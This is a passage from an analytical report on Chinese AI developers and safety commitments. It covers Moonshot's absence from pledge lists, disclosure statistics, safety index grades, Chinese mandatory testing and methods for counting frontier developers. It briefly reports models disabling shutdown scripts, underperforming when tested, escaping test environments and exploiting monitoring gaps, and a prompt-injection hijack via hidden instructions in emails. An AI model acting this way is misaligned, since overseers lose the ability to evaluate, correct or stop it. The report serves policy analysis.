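| Seoul | Google and Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Yes |

The last column is a judgement based on the other facts, so it needs a stated reason and should be easy to revise. Each entry also needs a date. An entry naming Tongyi Lab as Qwen's developer would have been correct in May 2026 but out of date within weeks.

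If the signing entity includes the unit that trains the models, the list-maker can mark the developer as signed. If another part of the group signed, the entry should say "signed through a subsidiary" until the group explains how far the promise extends. Investments belong in a separate note and should never be grounds for marking an unsigned developer as signed. The list-maker still has to decide how to count uncertain cases in a total, but these records let someone else check that decision.

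## Moonshot: on neither list

No Moonshot AI company appears on the Seoul list or the first Chinese list, whereas with Alibaba and ByteDance it is hard to tell which part of the company signed. Yet Moonshot builds some of the world's strongest models, and it has taken at least one notable safety measure, though as far as anyone can tell it has signed neither text.

### Moonshot's place at the frontier

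Moonshot was already close to the frontier while companies were still joining the lists. In January 2025, Singer compared Moonshot's reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, with OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had by then shown the much stronger o3, so Moonshot was competing with OpenAI's previous generation of models.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, came closer. Moonshot admitted in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Fortune (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 had "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the post that claim applies only to one exercise, in which the models tried to speed up code for graphics chips.

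Independent results support Moonshot's more modest account. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one of Artificial Analysis's tests of office work and second to Claude Fable 5 on another.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. It is K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth among 215 comparable models, with a score about twice the median. The extra training raised that score by 11 points, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

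Moonshot's own figures are less useful for comparing companies. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computing tasks, it reported 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro and 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But a report on the launch of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max three weeks later listed Opus 5.5 at 59.6 per cent on the same test. Opus 5.5's two scores differ by almost seven points, about ten times its lead over K3.1 Pro. Part of the reason is probably that the harness, the software through which a model uses tools, varies between evaluations.

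On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, up from 3 points at launch. Newer American models probably account for much of the increase, though a revision of the index could also have shifted the scores. The article also reported that Moonshot had taken 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a proprietary American model. A lag of about three months is well within the wider definition of a frontier AI developer.

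In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training its models on the output of American ones, Lawfare reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". If the accusation is true, Moonshot may depend on American progress and find it hard to take the lead. But it would still meet the definition of a frontier AI developer, which is based on what a company's models can do.

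### How certain its absence is

Moonshot was not among the twenty names on the Seoul list in June 2026, and there is no evidence that it has signed since.

The first Chinese list is harder to check because its company names are translated literally. Moonshot's Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "the dark side of the moon", so a search for "Moonshot" could miss it. But all seventeen legal names in the China AI Industry Alliance text belong to other identifiable companies, so Moonshot was not among the first signatories under any name.

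Moonshot's present status is less certain, because it could be one of the five unnamed companies that signed the Chinese commitments later. It does not seem to have announced a signature, though signatories have a reason to do so, since the text presents such commitments as a way to earn the trust of the global community. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that Moonshot did not sign, because the five later signatories attracted little notice.

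### Why Moonshot is missing

Neither the company nor the organisers of either list appear to have explained why Moonshot is on neither. There are three possible explanations, and they would lead to very different conclusions about the company.

The organisers may never have asked Moonshot to sign. It is not known whether Moonshot was among the Chinese companies that the Seoul organisers approached. The first signatories of the Chinese list included Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which are also start-ups that build language models, so its organisers were not looking only for large, established companies. They could still have overlooked Moonshot, or started with companies they already worked with.

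Alternatively, Moonshot may have declined an invitation. Because it releases its weights, it might have been concerned about the Seoul text's promise to hold back a dangerous model. That does not explain its absence from the Chinese list well, since the Chinese text contains no such promise and DeepSeek signed it despite also releasing its weights. The best explanation for low Chinese participation in Seoul, a preference for commitments that began in China, does not fit Moonshot either, because it was missing from the Chinese list too.

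Finally, Moonshot may have signed either list without the public record showing it. This could have happened only since June 2026 for the Seoul list, but at any time after the first signatures for the Chinese list.

Saying that Moonshot "refused" to sign assumes that it was invited, and nobody has documented an invitation. If it was never asked, its absence from the lists does not reflect a decision about safety promises. It may also have signed without anyone recording it, in which case it has already made the promise that critics might accuse it of avoiding.

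Moonshot may soon have to disclose more about itself. According to China Daily, Bloomberg reported in October that the company had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and hoped to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. Companies normally describe their main risks to investors when they go public, and Thorbecke notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential dangers from AI. Moonshot's prospectus would be a natural place to mention any safety commitments it has made.

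### What it has done without signing

Moonshot's clearest safety measure concerns hacking, and there was good reason for it. In July, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The average was 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

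The network had no active defenders, so a real company would usually be a harder target. But according to NIST, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers had switched off their external safeguards, which are on in the public versions. NIST published the results on 23 July, days before Moonshot was due to release K3's weights.

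Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability through its training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training material and from the environments in which it learns by trial and error, but kept general programming tasks. Unlike filters on the company's servers, this limit is part of the weights that people download, although they can weaken it by training the model further.

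Moonshot measured the effect of the safety measures with an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, while a similar version without the measures scored 90.5 per cent.

But K3.1 Pro did better on this test than K3. Moonshot "reduced" the model's hacking ability only compared with a version it never released, and people who download K3.1 Pro get a more capable hacking tool than they had before. This is not very surprising, because K3.1 Pro is built on K3, which had probably already learned a good deal about security, and a model that gets better at programming also tends to get better at finding flaws in programs.

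About a week before the announcement, the Chinese government published draft rules that would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Such rules could affect Moonshot, whose model weights are available to foreigners. However, Moonshot must have filtered the data before it trained the model, so the published draft cannot have prompted the decision to filter, although it may have encouraged the company to publicise it.

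Moonshot also said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This more general aim is the closest thing it has to a red line, and it goes further than anything in the Chinese commitments. But it is an aim rather than a promise, it covers only cyber risk, and the word "absolute" makes it quite permissive.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 55 on a test of hacking and the best closed model scores 80. Moonshot could release the weights of a model that scores 78 and still meet its aim, because the absolute frontier would remain at 80. Under DeepSeek's policy, the same model would need a red-line analysis and the ethics committee's approval.

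The difference matters because the best closed models are not always available to the public. In July, Fortune reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was reputedly the strongest model for hacking and that only a small number of businesses could use it. An open-weight model slightly weaker than Mythos 5 would give almost the same ability to everyone else without extending the frontier. Moonshot argues, as DeepSeek does, that open weights also help defenders, citing organisations with old software that nobody else examines. Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more probably depends on whether defenders can fix flaws as fast as attackers can find them.

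Moonshot has disclosed less about other risks. In its launch post for K3, it warned of "excessive proactiveness," meaning that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. The company advised developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions. The warning is useful and similar to the transparency measures in the Chinese commitments, but Moonshot leaves customers to handle the problem. In August 2026, the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left its test environment during a cybersecurity test.

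Moonshot has no known safety framework. It was not among the twelve companies that METR listed as having one in December 2025, and it does not appear to have published one since. It also does not seem to have announced limits for the other areas that DeepSeek's policy covers, which are chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Outsiders know roughly how Moonshot handled one risk in one model, but not what test result would make it keep the next model's weights private.

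### StepFun

StepFun, the maker of the Step models, is also on neither the Seoul list nor the first Chinese list, again with no public explanation.

StepFun has a weaker claim than Moonshot to being a frontier AI developer. Artificial Analysis includes StepFun in a chart of fifteen developers, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests that its models are worth comparing with theirs. But a developer can appear in such a chart and still be well behind the leaders. Almost any reasonable reference list would include Moonshot, but whether StepFun belongs on one depends on how far behind the best models a developer can be and still count as frontier.

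## What signatories and non-signatories have published

There is little sign that Chinese developers who signed safety commitments publish more about safety than those who did not, mainly because hardly any of them publish much. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), China Economic Review's summary of a Reuters story, reports that the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. Nine of those 31 had a result available by launch.

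### What SemiAnalysis counted

According to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian news report on the review, SemiAnalysis counted specific results for a particular version of a model on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not general promises to take safety seriously.

The table divides up the 857 releases. The figures of 6 and 13 come from subtracting the published numbers from one another.

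| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A result, but apparently no clear date | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some disclosure, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The late results appeared a median of 42 days after the model's release, and the slowest took 349 days. A delay matters more for open-weight models because people will already have downloaded them by then.

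Of the nine results published on time, only four described how safely the model behaved, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm. So about one release in 300 came with published tests for the kind of severe risk that the Seoul commitments address. SecurityLab says Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to having a proper assessment of these abilities.

The figure of 3.6 per cent probably makes developers look somewhat worse than they are, because it gives every release equal weight. A company that publishes one model in eight sizes, each in a basic and a chat version, could be counted as having 16 releases. If it tests the largest chat model thoroughly and publishes only those results, its disclosure rate is about 6 per cent, although it has reported on the version most likely to be dangerous. A company that releases a single model and publishes the same tests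 scores 100 per cent.

Small variants can't explain all the missing results, however. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93 per cent of reasoning models, which include many of the developers' most capable systems.

The review covers only Chinese companies, so it does not show how they compare with American ones. It also counts publications, so it would miss even extensive testing that a developer did not disclose.

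### Comparing developers by signature

The nine developers fall into three groups. The table uses the Seoul list as it stood in June 2026 and the first Chinese list, from December 2024. If Moonshot or StepFun signed the Chinese text later, the last group would shrink or disappear.

| Signed | Developers | Known safety framework | Notable disclosure on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts | Zhipu, MiniMax | None | Zhipu's results for GLM-5.3 |
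| Chinese text only | Alibaba, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek | DeepSeek's, since December 2026 | DeepSeek's release policy; Alibaba's account of how it trained Qwen4-Max |
| Neither | Moonshot, StepFun | None | Moonshot's hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Neither China Economic Review nor SecurityLab gives SemiAnalysis's count for each company, but the totals set a rough ceiling on disclosure rates. The nine developers averaged about 95 releases each. If Zhipu and MiniMax made about 190 between them, 95 per cent of their releases would have come out without a launch-day result even if all nine such results were theirs. If all 31 results belonged to the seven signatories, and those companies made an average number of releases, their disclosure rate would be below 5 per cent. Signing clearly did not make disclosure normal, although a company with few releases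 could have done much better than these rates.

It would be more informative to compare the same companies before and after they signed, because many of the 857 releases predate both texts and it would be unfair to judge a 2022 model by a commitment made in December 2024. Reasoning models allow a rough test, since Chinese developers released very few of them before late 2024. Of these models, 93 per cent had no published results, almost the same as the 94.9 per cent for all releases. If the Chinese commitments had changed what companies publish, the share for reasoning models should be noticeably lower. The figure includes models from Moonshot and StepFun, which limits the test, but it shows no sign of a large effect.

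DeepSeek's framework is weak evidence that signing is linked to publishing. Seven of the nine developers are signatories, so if exactly one of the nine had published a framework for reasons unrelated to signing, there would still be a 78 per cent chance that it was a signatory. Zhipu's results for GLM-5.3 are slightly better evidence, because only two of the nine signed both texts, but Zhipu's reporting has been patchy. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tried to hijack the earlier GLM-5.2 with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, it noted that Zhipu had published no results of its own on the security of agents.

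Moonshot, which is not known to have signed either text, published scores from an internal hacking test in October 2026, after SemiAnalysis's review had closed. Under the review's criteria, the scores would probably count as a result on a dangerous capability, which most signatories' releases lack.

The timing of recent disclosures suggests that shared pressure is a more likely cause than signed commitments. Moonshot published its scores in October, the same month Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. Alibaba described its measures for Qwen4-Max in November, and DeepSeek released its policy in December. Of these four companies, one had signed nothing, one had signed through a subsidiary and two had signed almost two years earlier. All four felt pressure that autumn from stronger hacking abilities, foreign scrutiny and proposed Chinese export rules. Thorbecke (2026),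 in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argued on 1 December that safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a sideshow.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, and used a questionnaire to fill in gaps.

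Three of the nine companies in the index are Chinese. Alibaba received a D− overall, Zhipu scored almost the same, and DeepSeek received an F. All three have signed the Chinese commitments, so the index cannot show whether signing those made a difference. Readers can only use it to compare Zhipu, which also signed in Seoul, with the other two, which did not.

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, gives a more detailed comparison. "Existential safety" refers to a company's preparations for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival.

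| Category, December 2025 | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | D− | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | C− | C− | D+ |

Of these four categories, safety frameworks was the only one in which Zhipu scored higher than both Alibaba and DeepSeek. Zhipu had incorrectly stated that it had published a safety framework, which may have helped its grade. By the summer of 2026, Alibaba had caught up, and both companies had a D− in that category. DeepSeek received the same grade as Zhipu on information sharing in 2025, although it did not answer the questionnaire.

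Signing in Seoul also appears to be an unreliable guide to how companies from other countries scored in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Three signatories led the index, Anthropic with 2.66 points out of 4, OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). But xAI and Mistral, which also signed, received Fs along with DeepSeek and finished below Alibaba, which did not sign.

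The only companies that did not answer the questionnaire were the three with an F and Alibaba, which narrowly avoided one. Companies that explain their practices give the reviewers more to credit, so a low grade may partly reflect a missing response. This matters less for judging what companies publish than for judging how safe their models are, and eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

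DeepSeek's F is also partly out of date, because the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six months before DeepSeek published its policy. A new edition would have to consider the policy and would very likely raise DeepSeek's grade for safety frameworks.

### Mandatory tests in China

Chinese developers could object that they test their models for the authorities whether or not they publish the results, which is a serious argument against judging them by voluntary publication. Companies must submit a safety assessment to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launching a generative AI service. This requirement applies to Moonshot and StepFun as well as Zhipu, which may be one reason why signing commitments makes so little difference.

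Most of the testing concerns what a model says. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued requirements that list 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, of which 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden test questions and no more than 5 per cent of the test questions it ought to answer.

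The second limit on refusals is sensible because without it a company could pass with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. The newsletter Lingua Sinica points out that a substantial part of the regulator's tests checks conformity with the Communist Party's definition of safety. It contrasts these tests with research by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tested Chinese and Western models for similar hazards and did not treat politically sensitive answers as a safety risk.

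The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and the total has grown since. Registration does not guarantee that a company follows the rules, and officials continue to check services afterwards. In December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published the results of a year of police inspections of registered models and services. Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, reports that more than 60 per cent of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 services had not implemented the required cybersecurity protections. The bureau did not name the companies or give the number inspected, so the findings may not apply to the nine leading developers.

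In July 2025, CAICT also released safety evaluations of nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to the ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but most of the reported results were anonymous. An earlier issue of the newsletter, *Abandoned?*, found that CAICT also published quarterly scores from its regular benchmark without attributing them to companies.

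These evaluations support the developers' objection because they show that SemiAnalysis's method would largely miss some of the testing that takes place. The method would also have excluded most of the practices that eighteen companies disclosed to CAICT the same month, unless the disclosures included results for particular models. But anonymous results are of limited use to the public, because someone choosing between a Qwen and a GLM model can't tell from them which models are high-risk.

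The state is still expanding its testing, and in July 2026 the authorities began building a new safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes it as a response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. These are real problems for users, but they are quite different from the dangers that independent testers have found in the most capable models. In October, a Chinese AI safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Testing a model with a bank of forbidden questions would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

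Mandatory testing is good evidence that Chinese developers do test their models, but much weaker evidence that they test for severe risks, because the filing requirements focus on other things.

### Framework 3.0 and frontier risks

Chinese officials take severe AI risks seriously, at least in what they publish. In September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* set out the risks of AI and recommended ways to manage them. The committee drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It updates versions from 2024 and 2025.

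The new version covers loss of control. TC260 notes that AI has begun to improve itself and could develop faster than people can predict and control. It warns of models that access computer systems without permission, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It also cites reported cases of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

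These cases also raise doubts about the filing tests. If a model can recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour, a company that honestly follows the official procedure can still get a misleading result. TC260 describes such behaviour as a new challenge to the validity of safety evaluations.

On cyber risk, TC260 distinguishes people who use AI to carry out attacks beyond their own skills from agents that start an attack themselves while pursuing a legitimate task. It also recognises that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The Chinese commitments are less specific about open-source projects.

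TC260 does not set mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models, according to SecurityLab. Chinese rules mostly govern applications, content and the behaviour of agents. They do not yet require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so a company that agrees with all of TC260's framework could still release a model without checking whether it can carry out a cyberattack.

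The government also wants people to adopt AI quickly. TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority, although it says development and safety deserve equal weight. A state plan sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. SemiAnalysis concluded that safety policy in China currently affects services already in operation more than it affects how fast companies develop and release frontier models.

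TC260 calls for active study of common rules for catastrophic risks, so stricter requirements may follow. For now, DeepSeek's voluntary policy of December 2026 requires more of the company before it releases a dangerous model than TC260's framework does.

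## Counting frontier developers from the two lists

Signatures are a poor guide both to what Chinese developers publish about safety and to how many leading developers there are. Counting China's leading AI companies from the Seoul list gives three, compared with 22 from the Chinese list. SemiAnalysis reviewed nine, including some that signed neither text.

### The five later signatories

The count depends on whether any frontier developers, such as Moonshot, joined the Chinese list after December 2024. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the Shanghai conference of July 2025, names all five newcomers: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin.

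So Moonshot and StepFun were not among the later signatories. Six months after the conference, CAICT's total was still 22, so the two companies had almost certainly not signed by January 2026 either, and there is no sign that they have signed since. The Seoul list was also stable, and CAICT counted 20 signatories as of September 2025.

One of StepFun's founders, Zhu Yibo, signed the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025, in which scientists and other experts called for red lines and for safety assurances from frontier developers. A personal signature doesn't belong in a count of company pledges, but it is a reason not to read StepFun's absence as indifference to severe risks.

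### Coverage and precision

The number of companies on at least one of the two lists is the sum of the lists' lengths minus the number of companies on both. In January 2025, when Singer wrote that sixteen new Chinese companies had joined the sixteen from Seoul, the total was 16 + 17 − 1, or 32. By February, the Seoul list had grown to 20, and MiniMax and 01.AI had joined Zhipu on both lists, so the total was 20 + 17 − 3, or 34. Five later Chinese signatories raised it to 39.

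The table compares the lists with the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's review. China Economic Review names the nine as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Precision here is the share of a list's Chinese companies that are among the nine.

| List | All companies | Chinese companies | Of the nine | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 11% | 100% |
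| Seoul, February 2025 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 22% | 67% |
| Chinese, December 2024 | 17 | 17 | 7 | 78% | 41% |
| Chinese, July 2025 | 22 | 22 | 7 | 78% | 32% |
| Both, January 2025 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 78% | 41% |
| Both, February 2025 | 34 | 17 | 7 | 78% | 41% |
| Both, July 2025 | 39 | 22 | 7 | 78% | 32% |

Combining the two lists adds no Chinese companies to those on the Chinese list, because all three Chinese companies on the Seoul list also signed the Chinese commitments. Moonshot and StepFun are on neither list.

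The Chinese list became less useful for counting frontier developers as it grew. None of the five newcomers is among the nine, so the list includes no more of the nine than before, and they make up a smaller share of it. It now has 15 companies from outside the nine, including two state-owned telecoms operators or their subsidiaries, three security companies and several specialists in image recognition. Counting them all as frontier developers would more than double the Chinese total.

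These figures count ByteDance as a signatory through Volcano Engine. If that signature does not extend to the team that trains ByteDance's models, the Chinese list covers six of the nine, or 67 per cent, and its precision falls to 27 per cent.

### How much depends on the nine

SemiAnalysis chose "leading" Chinese developers, which is not quite the same as frontier developers, and other selections would be reasonable. A stricter list might include only companies whose models came close to the American leaders on a major test in 2026. Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba would qualify based on the results described earlier. A broader list might add Xiaomi, Meituan and Ant Group to the nine, since all three train their own language models.

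| Reference list | Developers | Covered by Seoul list | Covered by Chinese list | Precision of Chinese list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 1 (33%) | 2 (67%) | 9% |
| SemiAnalysis | 9 | 2 (22%) | 7 (78%) | 32% |
| Generous | 12 | 2 (17%) | 8 (67%) | 36% |

The number of developers quadruples from the first row to the last, but the Chinese list's coverage stays between two thirds and four fifths. Its precision is low in every row. DeepSeek may well belong on the strict list too, which would raise the Chinese list's coverage of that list to 75 per cent. Moonshot is on all three reference lists but neither list of signatories, so its omission is an error under any reasonable standard.

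### The effect on a world total

A worldwide count also needs a reference list of developers outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) covers five non-Chinese companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. It also covers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, so the Institute did not choose companies because they had signed. Adding the five non-Chinese companies to SemiAnalysis's nine gives 14 developers.

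The Seoul list includes seven of the 14 frontier developers on the reference list. These are all five of the non-Chinese developers but only two of the nine Chinese ones. Counting from the Seoul list would give 17 frontier developers outside China and three in China, whereas the reference list has five and nine.

The Institute picked a few prominent companies to grade, while SemiAnalysis surveyed one country more thoroughly. Because these standards differ, the last two numbers do not show that China has more frontier developers than the rest of the world. Including more American and European companies would narrow the gap, but seven Chinese developers would still be missing from the Seoul list.

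Combining the two lists of signatories raises coverage to 12 of 14, or 86 per cent, but the combined list also includes 27 names that are not on the reference list. China accounts for 15 per cent of the names on the Seoul list and 56 per cent of those on the combined list. This difference comes from adding a Chinese list, though readers who saw the two figures in separate articles might attribute it to rapid progress in Chinese AI.

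### Losing companies through their names

The figures above also assume that the person counting recognises each company from its legal name in the China AI Industry Alliance text. Searching that text for the nine developers' familiar names finds only four of them.

| Result of the search | Developers |
|---|---|
| Found | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu |
| Signed, but not found | DeepSeek, MiniMax, ByteDance |
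| Not found and did not sign | Moonshot, StepFun |

Coverage appears to be 44 per cent instead of 78 per cent. Worse, the search returns nothing for either DeepSeek, which signed, or Moonshot, which did not. China Economic Review calls Zhipu "Z.AI", so a program that used that name would also miss Zhipu and find only three of the nine companies.

The same problem affects the combined total. 01.AI and MiniMax are hard to recognise from their legal names, so anyone who carelessly compares the names with the Seoul list will find only Zhipu on both. Subtracting one company instead of three gives a combined total of 41 rather than 39. Failing to match names therefore overstates the number of signatories and understates the coverage of leading developers.

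### Estimating how many developers are missing

Statisticians have a method for estimating the size of a hidden population from two incomplete lists, and it is tempting to try it here. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A week later she catches 50 fish and finds that 10 have tags. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, then probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake do, so the lake has about 500 fish. In general:

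estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both lists

Researchers use the same method to estimate how many people have a disease, for instance from hospital records and a register of prescriptions. It is appealing for counting AI developers because it seems to need no reference list, only a way of deciding which signatories are at the frontier.

Seven of the nine developers signed in China, and two of those seven also signed in Seoul. The estimated total is 2 × 7 ÷ 2, or 7, which is the number of developers already on the lists. The estimate therefore misses Moonshot and StepFun, which are on neither list.

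Both Chinese developers that signed the Seoul commitments also signed the Chinese ones, so the number of developers on both lists equals the length of the shorter list. These two numbers cancel in the calculation, leaving the length of the longer list, which is seven. The result would still have been seven if China had twenty more leading developers that had signed neither.

The method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a company neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That seems unlikely here, because the Chinese text borrowed from the Seoul text, and a company comfortable with one public safety promise is probably more comfortable with a second. Companies that keep their distance from officials, or that organisers tend to overlook, may be missing from both lists, and the method cannot show how many of them there are.

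However, the full overlap does not by itself prove that the lists are linked. If the two Seoul signatories had been picked at random from the nine, the chance that both were also on the Chinese list would be 7/9 × 6/8, or 58 per cent. There would be a 39 per cent chance that only one was on it, and the formula would then give 14. In the remaining 3 per cent of cases, neither would be on it and the formula would require dividing by zero, so no outcome gives an estimate of nine. Even if the lists were independent, two Seoul signatories would be too few for a useful estimate.

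When applied to all signatories worldwide, the formula errs in the opposite direction, giving an estimate that is much too high. With 20 companies on the Seoul list, 22 on the Chinese list and three on both, the estimate is about 147. In January 2025, when only Zhipu was on both, it would have been 272. The overlap is much smaller than it would be between independent lists because American and European companies were unlikely to sign a pledge organised by a Chinese industry body.

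Mistakes in matching names can even make the estimate look more accurate. A search by familiar names finds four of the nine on the Chinese list, with only Zhipu on both, so the estimate becomes 2 × 4 ÷ 1, or 8. This is closer to nine than the 7 that correct matching gives, but only because one error partly offsets another.

### European and American lists

Other lists of signatories or members might seem to offer a way round the problem. For Chinese developers, most of them are worse.

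Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The first signatories named in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Mistral, are American or European. None of the nine Chinese developers appears to have signed.

The code's list of signatories is an unreliable guide to frontier developers in other countries too. Meta said it would not sign, while the German start-up Aleph Alpha did. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, any provider or "potential future provider" of a general-purpose model may sign, so a company can be on the list before it has a model. The Commission also allows for companies that opt out of some chapters, so a signature does not necessarily cover the chapter on severe risks.

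A longer list does not necessarily give a better count of frontier developers. A separate European code on labelling AI-generated content had about 190 signatories in August 2026, more than nine times as many as the Seoul commitments. According to an article on Huxiu, China's large-model developers were all absent, and Lenovo was the only Chinese company it named as a signatory. The article says signing could help these developers in Europe but might bring them into conflict with Chinese limits on sending frontier model weights abroad, while staying out means higher compliance costs. Developers can evidently be important in the European market without signing. European companies were adopting Chinese models, and Siemens was building Qwen into its product-management software.

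The Frontier Model Forum is more selective. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to share safety practices (The Star, *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*, 2023), and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members are mostly serious developers, so its precision is high. But no Chinese company is known to belong to it, so it misses all nine. Joining also requires more than a public promise, because members exchange information about their models' weaknesses and dangerous abilities. Exchanging this information would be legally awkward for Zhipu, which is on the US Entity List, even if the Forum wanted it as a member.

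Newer pledges may well have the same gap. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to build shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A count of frontier developers based on those four names would include no Chinese companies.

### Compute thresholds

Legal thresholds do not depend on which developers chose to sign. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times that of the EU's AI Act, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

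As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, where a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. When a developer publishes both the active parameter count and the number of training tokens, anyone can estimate the training compute and compare it with these thresholds. The table gives this estimate for one model from each of the four companies in this comparison, using figures from the developers' technical reports.

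| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

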